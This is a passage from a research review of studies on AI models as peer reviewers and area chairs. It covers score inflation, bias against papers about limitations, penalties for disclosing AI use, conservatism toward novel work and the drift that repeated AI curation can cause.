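| Rating in the review set aside | AI-assisted papers | Extra points for AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.038 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.082 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.090 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.369 |

The average, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, is 0.05 points, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest preference. If ratings of the same ICLR paper have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and each paper has one AI-assisted and three human reviews, the margin of error is roughly 0.6 points for the 29 best papers and 0.17 for all 333. A true preference of a fifth of a point could therefore have gone undetected.

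The result for accepted papers is similarly inconclusive. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on accepted ICLR papers, b₃ fell from 0.376 to 0.134 and was no longer significant, but its confidence interval (−0.120 to 0.387) still included the original estimate. They found no significant favour at NeurIPS or ICML either, but those samples also had few AI-assisted papers.

One result fits their explanation less well. When they ran the regression separately for each quality group, b₃ was about 0.1 for the weakest papers, 0.5 for middling ones and 0.2 for the best. If leniency towards weak papers fully explained the effect, b₃ should have been small in the middle groups. The likely reason is that a single review measures quality badly, so AI-assisted papers that happened to get a 5 may have been worse than human-written papers that got a 5. The same-paper comparison avoids this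 problem, and it showed almost no effect in the middle groups.

Neither method can show whether AI-assisted reviewers are lenient on AI-assisted papers or human reviewers are harsh on them. In the lowest-quality group, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point below human-written ones. The papers may have been worse, or the reviewers may dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot.

The text detector is also dated. It relies on word frequencies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it can miss text by other models and text that authors have edited well. Papers it misses end up in the human-written group, which would make any real preference for AI-written papers look smaller. The papers it flags probably have the most conspicuous AI prose, and their authors may have been less careful than other users of AI.

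### Reviews written entirely by a model

People who use AI to write a review can still choose their own rating. To see how a model rates papers on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, 60 of which were AI-assisted. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews. Almost all of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper.

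GPT-4o rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and human-written papers 1.62 points higher, a significant difference of 0.625. This difference doesn't establish favouritism, because a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 would produce a larger one. Human reviewers in the table of ICLR averages rated AI-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than human-written ones, so giving every paper the same score would produce a difference of 0.97. Among accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups barely differed, the corresponding difference for GPT-4o was −0.04.

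Other models have the same weakness. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, working from the text alone, gave every group an average score between 7.0 and 7.2.

A model can score papers within a narrow range and still tell them apart. Fichtl and colleagues found that human reviewers rated accepted papers 1.53 points above rejected ones, while GPT-5 rated them only 0.87 points higher. But GPT-5's scores also varied about half as much (a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 1.9 for humans), so relative to the spread of its scores, it separated the two groups about as well as people did. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same scores, so a higher acceptance threshold would help with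 GPT-5's scores but not with theirs.

AI-written reviews that people submit under their own names are much less inflated than GPT-4o's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 ICLR 2026 reviews classed as entirely AI-written with 9,000 classed as human-written. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human-written ones. Perhaps many reviewers let a model write the text but choose the score themselves, or perhaps newer models give lower scores than GPT-4o.

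Sharma and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reviews matched the conference's decisions slightly less often than human reviews did (73.8% versus 77.7%), counting a rating above 5 as a vote to accept. Nearly all the mismatches (91.6%, excluding papers whose review gave a 5) were votes to accept a paper that the conference rejected.

### A simulated conference with AI authors

The LLM-REVal simulation studies papers that a model wrote from start to finish. Li and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and gave each paper's keywords to a research agent built on two DeepSeek models. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote a matching paper in the ICLR format. In the study's current version, which uses reviewer models from 2026, an AI reviewing system then scored both papers in each pair. A single model played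 three reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair. The system accepted a paper if its average score was 6 or higher.

| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

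AI-written papers scored between 0.14 and 0.33 points higher, depending on the reviewer. The effect on acceptance was large, particularly with DeepSeek and Gemini, presumably because many papers scored close to 6. DeepSeek gave papers by its sister models a smaller advantage than GPT-5.5 gave papers by its own, so a preference for its own family can't be the main explanation.

To test whether the AI papers deserved their higher scores, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the AI paper's lead was largest, about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science, two per pair, compared the papers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties.

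This check exaggerates the mismatch between AI reviewers and people. Every score contains some random error, and in the pairs with the largest gaps, the errors will usually have favoured the AI paper. Even an unbiased reviewer would look mistaken on pairs chosen this way. The sample is also so small that a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time if the annotators had no preference. A random sample of the 100 pairs would have been a fairer test.

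A more basic weakness is that the AI papers report experiments that nobody ran. Running them would have been expensive and difficult, so a model predicted the results, and Li and colleagues capped each improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. Even with the cap, predicted results may still be tidier than real ones, with fewer failed runs and exceptions to explain. The simulation shows that AI reviewers can rate papers with made-up results above papers with real ones, but not how they would rate experiments that an AI system had actually run.

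As in other studies of past submissions, the reviewer models may have memorised some of the human papers in training, which could raise or lower the scores. Memorisation might also explain some of GPT-5.5's success in a separate test, where it matched ICLR's decisions on 80 of 100 human papers, half of which had been accepted.

### Six rounds of review and revision

Li and colleagues had a model revise rejected papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmit them, for up to six rounds in total. In the first revision, average scores rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points for human papers and by 0.27 to 0.43 for AI papers. Some of that rise would have occurred without any changes, because the papers had been selected for low scores and some of those scores were low by chance.

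To see whether the papers had improved, the team examined 22 pairs of original and revised papers. They collected the complaints that appeared only in reviews of the originals, and excluded 56 that rewriting alone couldn't fix, such as requests for new baselines. Annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174 complaints (47%), which Li and colleagues take as consistent with the higher scores. But the reviewers also dropped the other 93, which the revisions hadn't addressed, and the 56 that rewriting couldn't fix. At least with these reviewers, then, the disappearance of a complaint is weak evidence that a paper has improved.

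Some human papers still had low scores after the sixth round. Most were about risks or limitations, such as analyses of why models fail, audits for bias and studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Over five revisions, GPT-5.5's average score for these papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 and DeepSeek's fell from 5.60 to 5.15, while Gemini's rose from 5.70 to 5.75. Yet their human reviewers had given them average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

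A matched comparison supports the finding, which would be weak if it rested only on papers chosen because they stayed low. Li and colleagues paired each paper about limitations with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rated the limitation papers 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek rated them 0.313 points lower. For each reviewer, this penalty is larger than the advantage for AI-authored papers, so in the simulation a paper's subject mattered more than whether a model had written it.

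Li and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses biases them against negative subjects. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract got lower scores, but AI-written papers, which kept a positive tone whatever the subject, got higher scores the more such keywords they had. This suggests that tone may matter as well as topic. Another possibility is that AI reviewers treat a discussion of failures as a list of faults. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviewers were far more likely than human reviewers to repeat limitations that authors had admitted.

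### Reconciling the two results

Sharma and colleagues used conference data to test whether the gap between AI-assisted and human reviews is wider for AI-assisted papers. Li and colleagues used a simulation to test whether AI reviewers score AI-authored papers above human ones, and they have human verdicts on only 15 pairs. The advantage of 0.14 to 0.33 points for AI-authored papers in the simulation could be partly deserved. Even if none of it is, the lower part of that range is compatible with the conference data, which don't rule out a bias of about 0.2 points.

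The papers also differ in how much AI contributed. An AI-assisted paper in the conference data may contain some AI-written paragraphs about a person's research, whereas a model supplied the idea, text and results of every AI paper in the simulation. The conference data therefore can't show how AI reviewers treat papers produced entirely by AI. Style probably accounts for some of the AI papers' advantage in the simulation, since having a model rewrite 40% of the text of human papers raised their average score from 5.69 to 5.94.

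The best-supported conclusion is that AI reviewers are often too generous to weak papers, and that any extra favour they show AI-written papers is probably a few tenths of a point at most. This generosity can still help AI-written papers as a group if more of them than of human-written papers are weak. Changing the style of AI-written papers or hiding who wrote them wouldn't solve the problem, because the reviewer would be just as generous to weak papers by people, so a conference needs a reviewer that can tell weak papers from strong ones.

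Sharma and colleagues applied this reasoning to ICML's 2026 rules, under which ICML matched authors and reviewers by their declared policy on AI use, either conservative or permissive. They warned that this matching could send weak AI-assisted papers to lenient AI-assisted reviewers. ICML tested its policies in a randomized experiment, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a negligible effect on final decisions. An effect confined to a small group of weak papers could be hard to see in the average result.

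### Telling the reviewer how authors used AI

Comparing AI-assisted papers with human-written ones is becoming difficult because so many authors now use AI. ICLR requires a statement of AI use in every 2027 submission. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these statements in late 2026, and none said the work was done without AI. In 24 of the papers, AI had done some of the research largely on its own.

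The team then tested whether the statement itself affects AI reviewers. They took 150 of the papers and changed only this statement. Its versions described no AI use, AI help with writing, code or research, an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or AI doing everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

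Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change ratings. The changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and no confidence interval extended below −0.21. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings from three reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rating by 0.19 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 0.48 when asked for a rating alone, while Jev's most likely rating fell by 0.11. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement credited AI with everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest drop, 4.12 points, but this shrank to 0.51 when the model had to write a review first.

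A small rating penalty can get many papers rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on one AI reviewer's ratings, then took one accepted paper at a time and added a statement that an agent did the research. Where the effect was significant, the statement raised the rejection rate of these papers by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the reviewer, compared with reviewing them again without it. Using Jev's average rating instead of its most likely one raised the figure from 13 points to 77. The average can take many values between two whole ratings, so papers' scores are close together and a small drop puts a paper below many others.

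If experiments run by AI agents are wrong more often, a reviewer might have good reason to treat the statement disclosing AI's role as evidence about the paper. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with doubts should examine the code and data, which these reviewers did not do, and that penalising disclosure encourages authors to understate AI's role. Conferences could collect the statement without showing it to reviewers, just as they already hide authors' names for a similar reason.

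The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that credits AI with everything is also the only one in which the authors don't take responsibility for the content, which may explain part of its penalty. Nobody has run the same test on human reviewers. Still, the effect is the opposite of the simulation's. A model's prose may raise a paper's score slightly, but an open statement that an AI agent did the research can lower it.

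### A real conference with AI authors and reviewers

The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, held online in October 2025, is the nearest real case. It was the first venue to require AI authorship, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). Bianchi and colleagues, who organized it, received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each complete paper from 1 to 6, using instructions the organizers had tuned on past ICLR papers to match human scores. The 79 papers that averaged 4 or more went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers then read both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

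| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points, a large gap on a six-point scale. Gemini couldn't give more than 6, so if it rarely scored a paper below the human expert, the experts' average for these 79 papers was at most about 3.3. The AI reviewers together had given every paper an average of at least 4. The experts clearly thought less of the shortlist than the AI reviewers did, though some of that difference is expected because the organizers had picked the papers for their high AI scores.

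In one review, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had shown only their best results. The AI reviewers also found real mistakes, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate automated check compared each reference with search results, so it didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the paper. It flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions.

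Agents4Science had no human-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, but it does allow a comparison between degrees of AI involvement. Papers whose authors said AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. About 12% of them were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. The process as a whole therefore did not favour the most AI-driven work, although people made the final choice and the authors reported their own use of AI.

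### AI models as area chairs

An area chair reads a paper's reviews and recommends a decision in a *meta-review*. According to Sharma and colleagues' detector, up to 49% of ICLR's meta-reviews in 2025 were AI-assisted. For papers with similar scores, AI-assisted meta-reviews were more likely to recommend acceptance. The difference is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. The published margin of error is far too small for a sample of about 19,000 papers, but the difference would probably still be statistically significant with a correct one. Area chairs may use AI to summarize the case for acceptance but write rejections themselves because those need more careful argument, so the result doesn't show that AI makes them lenient.

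GPT-4o was much harsher when it made the decision alone. Sharma and colleagues gave it the original reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, of which the conference had accepted 107. GPT-4o accepted only 44 of those 107, rejected the other 63, and accepted none of the papers that the conference had rejected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may have taken the rating scale too literally. At ICLR an 8 is labelled "accept", but reviewers usually reserve it for very good papers.

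Mueller and colleagues found errors in the other direction when AI area chairs worked from AI reviews. Newsroom America describes a paper that the conference had rejected. All nine AI area chairs accepted it after reading AI-written reviews, but most rejected it after reading the original human reviews.

The two studies used different models and different papers, so they don't show whether AI area chairs are generally harsh or lenient. The case of the rejected paper does show that the verdict can depend on who wrote the reviews. If lenient AI reviewers give nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, even a strict AI area chair that reads only the reviews has little basis for deciding which papers to reject.

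## Resistance to novel and critical work

Average scores can hide how reviewers treat the few unusual papers. *Conservatism* in review means scoring a paper below others of equal quality because it is new, risky or unwelcome. A judge can be conservative and still rank ordinary papers well. In a closed pipeline, such a judge would discard unusual work in every round.

### Why conservatism is hard to measure

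A reviewer's score can be written as:

score = quality + c × novelty + error

The reviewer is conservative about new work if c is negative. This is hard to test because researchers usually have only reviewers' opinions as a measure of quality, and reviewers judge novelty at the same time. Comparing the average scores of new and familiar work doesn't solve the problem, because many untried ideas fail and new work may really be worse on average.

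Citations don't depend on the original reviewers, but they arrive late, especially for novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied about a million papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and highly novel if its score for such pairs was in the top 1% of its field. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in their field during the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Over 14 years, their odds were 40% higher. An evaluation based on two years of citations would therefore undervalue many of them.

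Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that leading journals resist novel work. But the data include only published papers, so they can't show whether those journals rejected the novel papers or never received them.

### Results that reviewers do not want

An experimenter can avoid the problem by sending reviewers the same study with different results. Mahoney did this in *Publication Prejudices* (1977) with 75 referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The invented paper reported a test of whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does.

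Every referee received the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and a second saw the same graph with the labels of two curves swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results with a discussion that argued for one side or the other. The 67 referees who replied gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

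| Version of the paper | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A referee who has good evidence for a theory has some reason to doubt a result that contradicts it, but that can't justify rating the methods lower when they were identical. An accidental mistake in the paper suggests how the gap arose. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones. The second group's criticism was correct, but most referees would have missed the same error in a paper with results they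 expected.

The groups were small, and these differences were barely statistically significant. Ambiguous results also fared worse than clearly unwelcome ones, so the referees may have favored clear results as well as welcome ones.

A larger trial by Emerson and colleagues had similar results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes how 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a manuscript about a clinical trial. One version reported a benefit and the other reported no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, found fewer errors in it and scored its methods higher, although the methods were identical in both versions.

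### New ideas in grant competitions

Mahoney's and Emerson's trials tested reactions to unwelcome or disappointing results, which are not necessarily new. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied novelty in a grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles.

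After adjusting for subject, the applicant's record and features of the text, the team estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

The direction of this effect is better supported than its size. The researchers could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and not significantly different from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove differences that had hidden the penalty. However, the adjusted estimate uses 689 scores, which cover only around 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. The adjustments include a separate term for each subject keyword, which is a lot to estimate from so few proposals.

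Boudreau and colleagues provide firmer evidence on expertise because they assigned evaluators to proposals at random. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it roughly a point lower than those whose research was furthest away. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. If so, sending every unusual proposal to the nearest specialist could lower its chances, even if the specialist's criticisms are sound.

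Sharing scores can make a panel more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 369 evaluators assessed 97 medical research proposals. After evaluators had given their own scores, the researchers randomly chose whether to show them higher or lower scores from other reviewers. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more points than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Comments from the second experiment suggest that evaluators looked for further weaknesses after seeing low scores.

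Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours grant proposals with few weaknesses over those with a better balance of strengths and weaknesses, but they did not compare novel proposals with familiar ones. Conference reviewers often raise their scores instead of lowering them. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR 2025 reviewers raised 30% of first-round ratings on papers that stayed in the conference and lowered only 1.5%. ICLR authors can answer criticism before the final ratings, but the grant applicants could not, so criticism may have the most influence when nobody replies to it.

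### Journals that favour novel papers

The main evidence against a general bias comes from journal records. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. The data include rejected papers, which Wang and colleagues could not see.

They measured how unusual each pairing of journals in a paper's reference list was. A paper's novelty score depended on its most unusual pairings and its conventionality score on its typical ones, so a paper could score high on both. After adjustment for other features, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

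Editors accounted for much of this advantage. They sent the most novel papers out for review 5.6 points more often, while reviewers' recommendations across the journals were not strongly linked to novelty. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors were still more likely to accept the novel ones.

But the most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above the least conventional fifth, more than three times the gap for novelty. Only *Cell* showed the opposite pattern. Overall, the journals seem to have preferred mostly familiar papers with a few unusual combinations. Teplitskiy and colleagues see no evidence of conservatism in this, which is fair if novelty means an occasional unusual combination, but the results are less encouraging for papers that depart from their field throughout.

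Differences between grants and journals may explain some of the conflict with Boudreau's results. A completed paper's findings can persuade sceptical reviewers, whereas a grant proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet. Reference lists also can't show whether a paper contradicts its field, so the journal results are compatible with Mahoney's. Journal records also leave out projects that researchers never began because they expected no one to fund or publish them.

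### Rejected papers that became influential

People who think reviewers suppress original work often point to famous papers that journals rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero looked for such cases systematically by following 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the journals accepted 62 of them and that 757 of the rest were published elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers. Editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

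The result is less damning than it sounds, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had chosen 62 at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Citations also don't show that the rejected papers were novel, and some may have suited a specialist journal better.

Still, according to EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), the research implies that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. An editor who rejects anything with an obvious weakness will exclude many poor papers, but also a few whose strengths outweigh the weakness.

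### Whether models can judge importance

An AI reviewer may fail to reward important work even if it has no bias against new ideas. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o review finance papers presented at the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research. The model's training data ended before the meetings. Given a three-sentence prompt, it scored each paper on originality, significance, correctness and clarity, and gave an overall score. The team averaged the scores from four runs and checked which papers were published in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

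A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published in those journals, after adjustment for its authors' reputations. Results for the separate scores varied. The table shows the factor by which the odds of publication changed with each additional standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported statistics. A value of 1 means no relationship.

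| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.00 (1.01–3.93) | 1.97 (1.11–3.50) |
| Clarity | 1.95 (1.20–3.17) | 1.63 (0.93–2.86) |
| Originality | 0.93 (0.62–1.41) | 0.86 (0.56–1.34) |
| Significance | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) | 1.48 (0.83–2.62) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. They found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers. GPT-4o judged importance no better after reading a published guide for referees, which says that most submissions are correct and that importance often decides whether they are accepted. With the guide, its overall score no longer predicted publication.

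The conclusion is plausible for GPT-4o, but the evidence for GPT-5 is weaker. Only 18 of the 276 finance papers in the analysis reached a top-three journal, so the estimates are imprecise. The interval for GPT-5's significance score includes the estimate for its correctness score, which means the study can't show that GPT-5 judges correctness better than significance. All the papers had also been selected for a conference, which probably removed many unimportant ones and made the remaining differences harder to detect.

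Publication is also a questionable measure of importance. If editors reject some important papers because the ideas are unfamiliar, a model that recognized those papers would look less accurate. Later citations would be a useful second test. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research by Card and DellaVigna on economics journals, which found that papers with better recommendations from human reviewers later received more citations, even among rejected papers. So human reviewers can partly predict future influence, though their scores barely predicted it among accepted NeurIPS papers.

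Lu and colleagues recommend that models do technical checks and people judge a paper's contribution. The economics journal *Econometrica* already uses an AI tool to look for technical and presentational problems in papers it has conditionally accepted. Dividing the work this way makes sense on this evidence, provided that the model's overall score doesn't decide which papers people review.

### Missing credit and active penalties

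A judge that can't recognize importance can put new work at a disadvantage even if it treats new and familiar papers alike. Suppose a safe paper is average in both soundness and importance, and a bold one is half a point below average in soundness but a point and a half above average in importance. If both qualities count equally, the bold paper is better by one point. A judge that can assess only soundness will rate the safe one half a point higher.

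Most of the evidence on models concerns this kind of missing credit. King and Worthington cite Shin and colleagues (2025) for the concern that AI reviewers fail to recognize or reward novelty. The three models that rated ICLR's oral papers no higher than its posters may have had the same problem. In Li and colleagues' simulated conference, papers about limitations received lower scores, which looks more like an active penalty, though for an unwelcome subject rather than a new idea.

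If a judge only ignores importance, an editor could add a person's rating of importance to its score. But if the judge penalizes unusual work, its ratings of correctness may also be distorted, as the ratings of methods were in Mahoney's experiment, and the added rating would not fix them.

### One taste applied everywhere

Disagreement among human reviewers is unfair to individual authors, but it gives unusual papers more chances. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, the acceptance rate was 32%, and a second set of reviewers accepted 47% of the papers that the first set had accepted. The second set must therefore have accepted about a quarter of the papers that the first set rejected (0.32 × 0.53 / 0.68).

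An unusual proposal's chance of finding a sympathetic reviewer depends on both the average penalty and how much scores vary. In Boudreau and colleagues' competition, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after adjustment for each proposal's average and each evaluator's severity. If all reviewers took one point off unusual work and scores were normally distributed, 28% of reviewers would still rate an unusual proposal above the average score of an equally good ordinary one. With three reviewers, the chance that at least one would do so is 62%.

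Repeated scores from several of the AI reviewers described earlier had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on a similar scale. With the same one-point penalty, a single run would rate the unusual proposal above the ordinary one's average 2.3% of the time, and at least one of three runs would do so 6.7% of the time. Because the model's scores vary so little, its bias is much harder to escape at any journal that uses it, even though the model is no more biased than the people in this example.

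Human reviewers in the same field also share tastes, which weakens the contrast. Mahoney's referees were all behaviourists, and another behaviourist journal might well have treated the paper the same way. Boudreau's evaluators gave the most novel proposals scores that were no more spread out than those of other proposals, so novelty did not divide them into admirers and sceptics. Within a field, an unusual paper's second chance may come mostly from ordinary disagreement between reviewers rather than from a group who like unusual work.

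Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were more likely than others to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. An idea that its own field neglects can therefore succeed among researchers with different assumptions. A single model reviewing for every field could prevent this if it applied the same preferences to all of them. The finance and accounting results can't show whether it would, because the two fields are too similar. A model might also adapt to each field's standards when a journal explains them.

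Using different models would preserve some variety, but it would not remove a preference they all share, such as the one against papers about limitations.

Variety among reviewers helps weak papers as well as good unusual ones get through by luck. If a judge did not penalize unusual work, making it less consistent would only add errors. A consistent bias is also easier to find and correct, since researchers can give a model thousands of matched papers and adjust it once. The argument for keeping varied reviewers is strongest for biases that nobody has thought to test. King and Worthington did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviews.

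### Did models learn caution from people?

Models could have learned caution from human reviews, since conferences such as ICLR publish theirs and developers train models on large amounts of public text. Some AI reviewers are linked to human reviews more directly, such as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Lu and colleagues mention. Its developers calibrated its scores on ICLR 2025 reviews. Such calibration rewards a system for matching human scores, including any penalty they contain for unusual work. King and Worthington cite evidence that models have learned from human data to favour well-known authors and institutions, but this doesn't show that they learned to resist new ideas.

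Simple imitation doesn't explain the finance results well. Referees in that field are told that importance often decides whether a paper is accepted, yet GPT-4o's scores for importance had no detectable relationship with editors' decisions. The model may have learned how reviewers write about importance without learning how they recognize it. The later training that makes chatbots agreeable may be another source of caution. Li and colleagues suspect that it lowers scores for papers with negative subjects.

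Mahoney's method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model pairs of papers that differ only in whether the results support the prevailing view, then repeat the test after training the model on human reviews. If the gap between the scores widened, human reviews would be a likely source of the bias. If a gap already existed and did not change, the bias would more likely come from the model's earlier training, although that may also have included human reviews. Testing the model before and after it is trained to be agreeable would show whether that training contributed.

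## How repeated selection turns a shared bias into drift

Most of the biases in the previous sections are small. A judge that adds a fifth of a point to papers in a certain style rarely changes the outcome for a clearly good or bad paper. But in a closed pipeline, the judge's choices in one round shape the work it selects from in the next, so a small bias can build up.

### The selection rule

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what repeated selection does to a generator. In each round, the generator produces several candidates, a curator picks one, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. Each output x has a reward r(x), which represents how much the curator likes it. The curator's choice is partly random, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r. With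 many candidates per choice, the probability of each output in the next round is:

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over current outputs)

Dividing by the average makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from this division, t rounds multiply each output's original probability by e^(t × r), so 20 rounds with a weak preference have the same effect as one round with a preference 20 times as strong.

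Ferbach and colleagues wrote about people choosing among four pictures from an image generator, but the same mathematics applies to an AI judge. They prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. This average approaches the highest value among the first generator's outputs, and the variance falls to zero. If the first generator has some chance of producing outputs with the top reward, the process ends with only those outputs, in their original relative proportions.

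The process therefore eventually removes any output that scores even slightly below the top reward. Outputs that tie for the top reward all remain, and these can still differ in other ways. The proofs assume that each generator learns the selected outputs perfectly from unlimited data and that the curator's preferences stay fixed.

In the team's experiments, the curator was an image classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. The classifier was more confident about some objects than others, and the mix of pictures became steadily more uneven, even though the rule seems neutral between objects.

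### Two styles of equal quality

Suppose a generator writes in two equally good styles, each half the time. The *log-odds* of a style with share p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 when the styles are equally common. If the judge rewards one style 0.1 more than the other, each round adds 0.1 to that style's log-odds. After 20 rounds, the log-odds is 2 and the style's share is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

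Now suppose that each round has a different reviewer, who leans 0.1 towards one style or the other at random. The expected log-odds stays at 0. Because the errors are independent, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and after 20 rounds it is 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. The table gives the range within one standard deviation.

| Rounds | Share with a constant lean of 0.1 | Typical range with a random lean of 0.1 |
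|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48–52% |
| 5 | 62% | 44–56% |
| 10 | 73% | 42–58% |
| 20 | 88% | 39–61% |
| 50 | 99% | 33–67% |

A larger random error has more effect at first, but the constant bias overtakes it. If the reviewers lean 0.3 either way at random, the typical random movement equals the effect of the constant 0.1 bias after nine rounds. After 100 rounds, the random movement is typically less than a third of the bias's effect. Adding reviewers to each round would shrink only the random movement.

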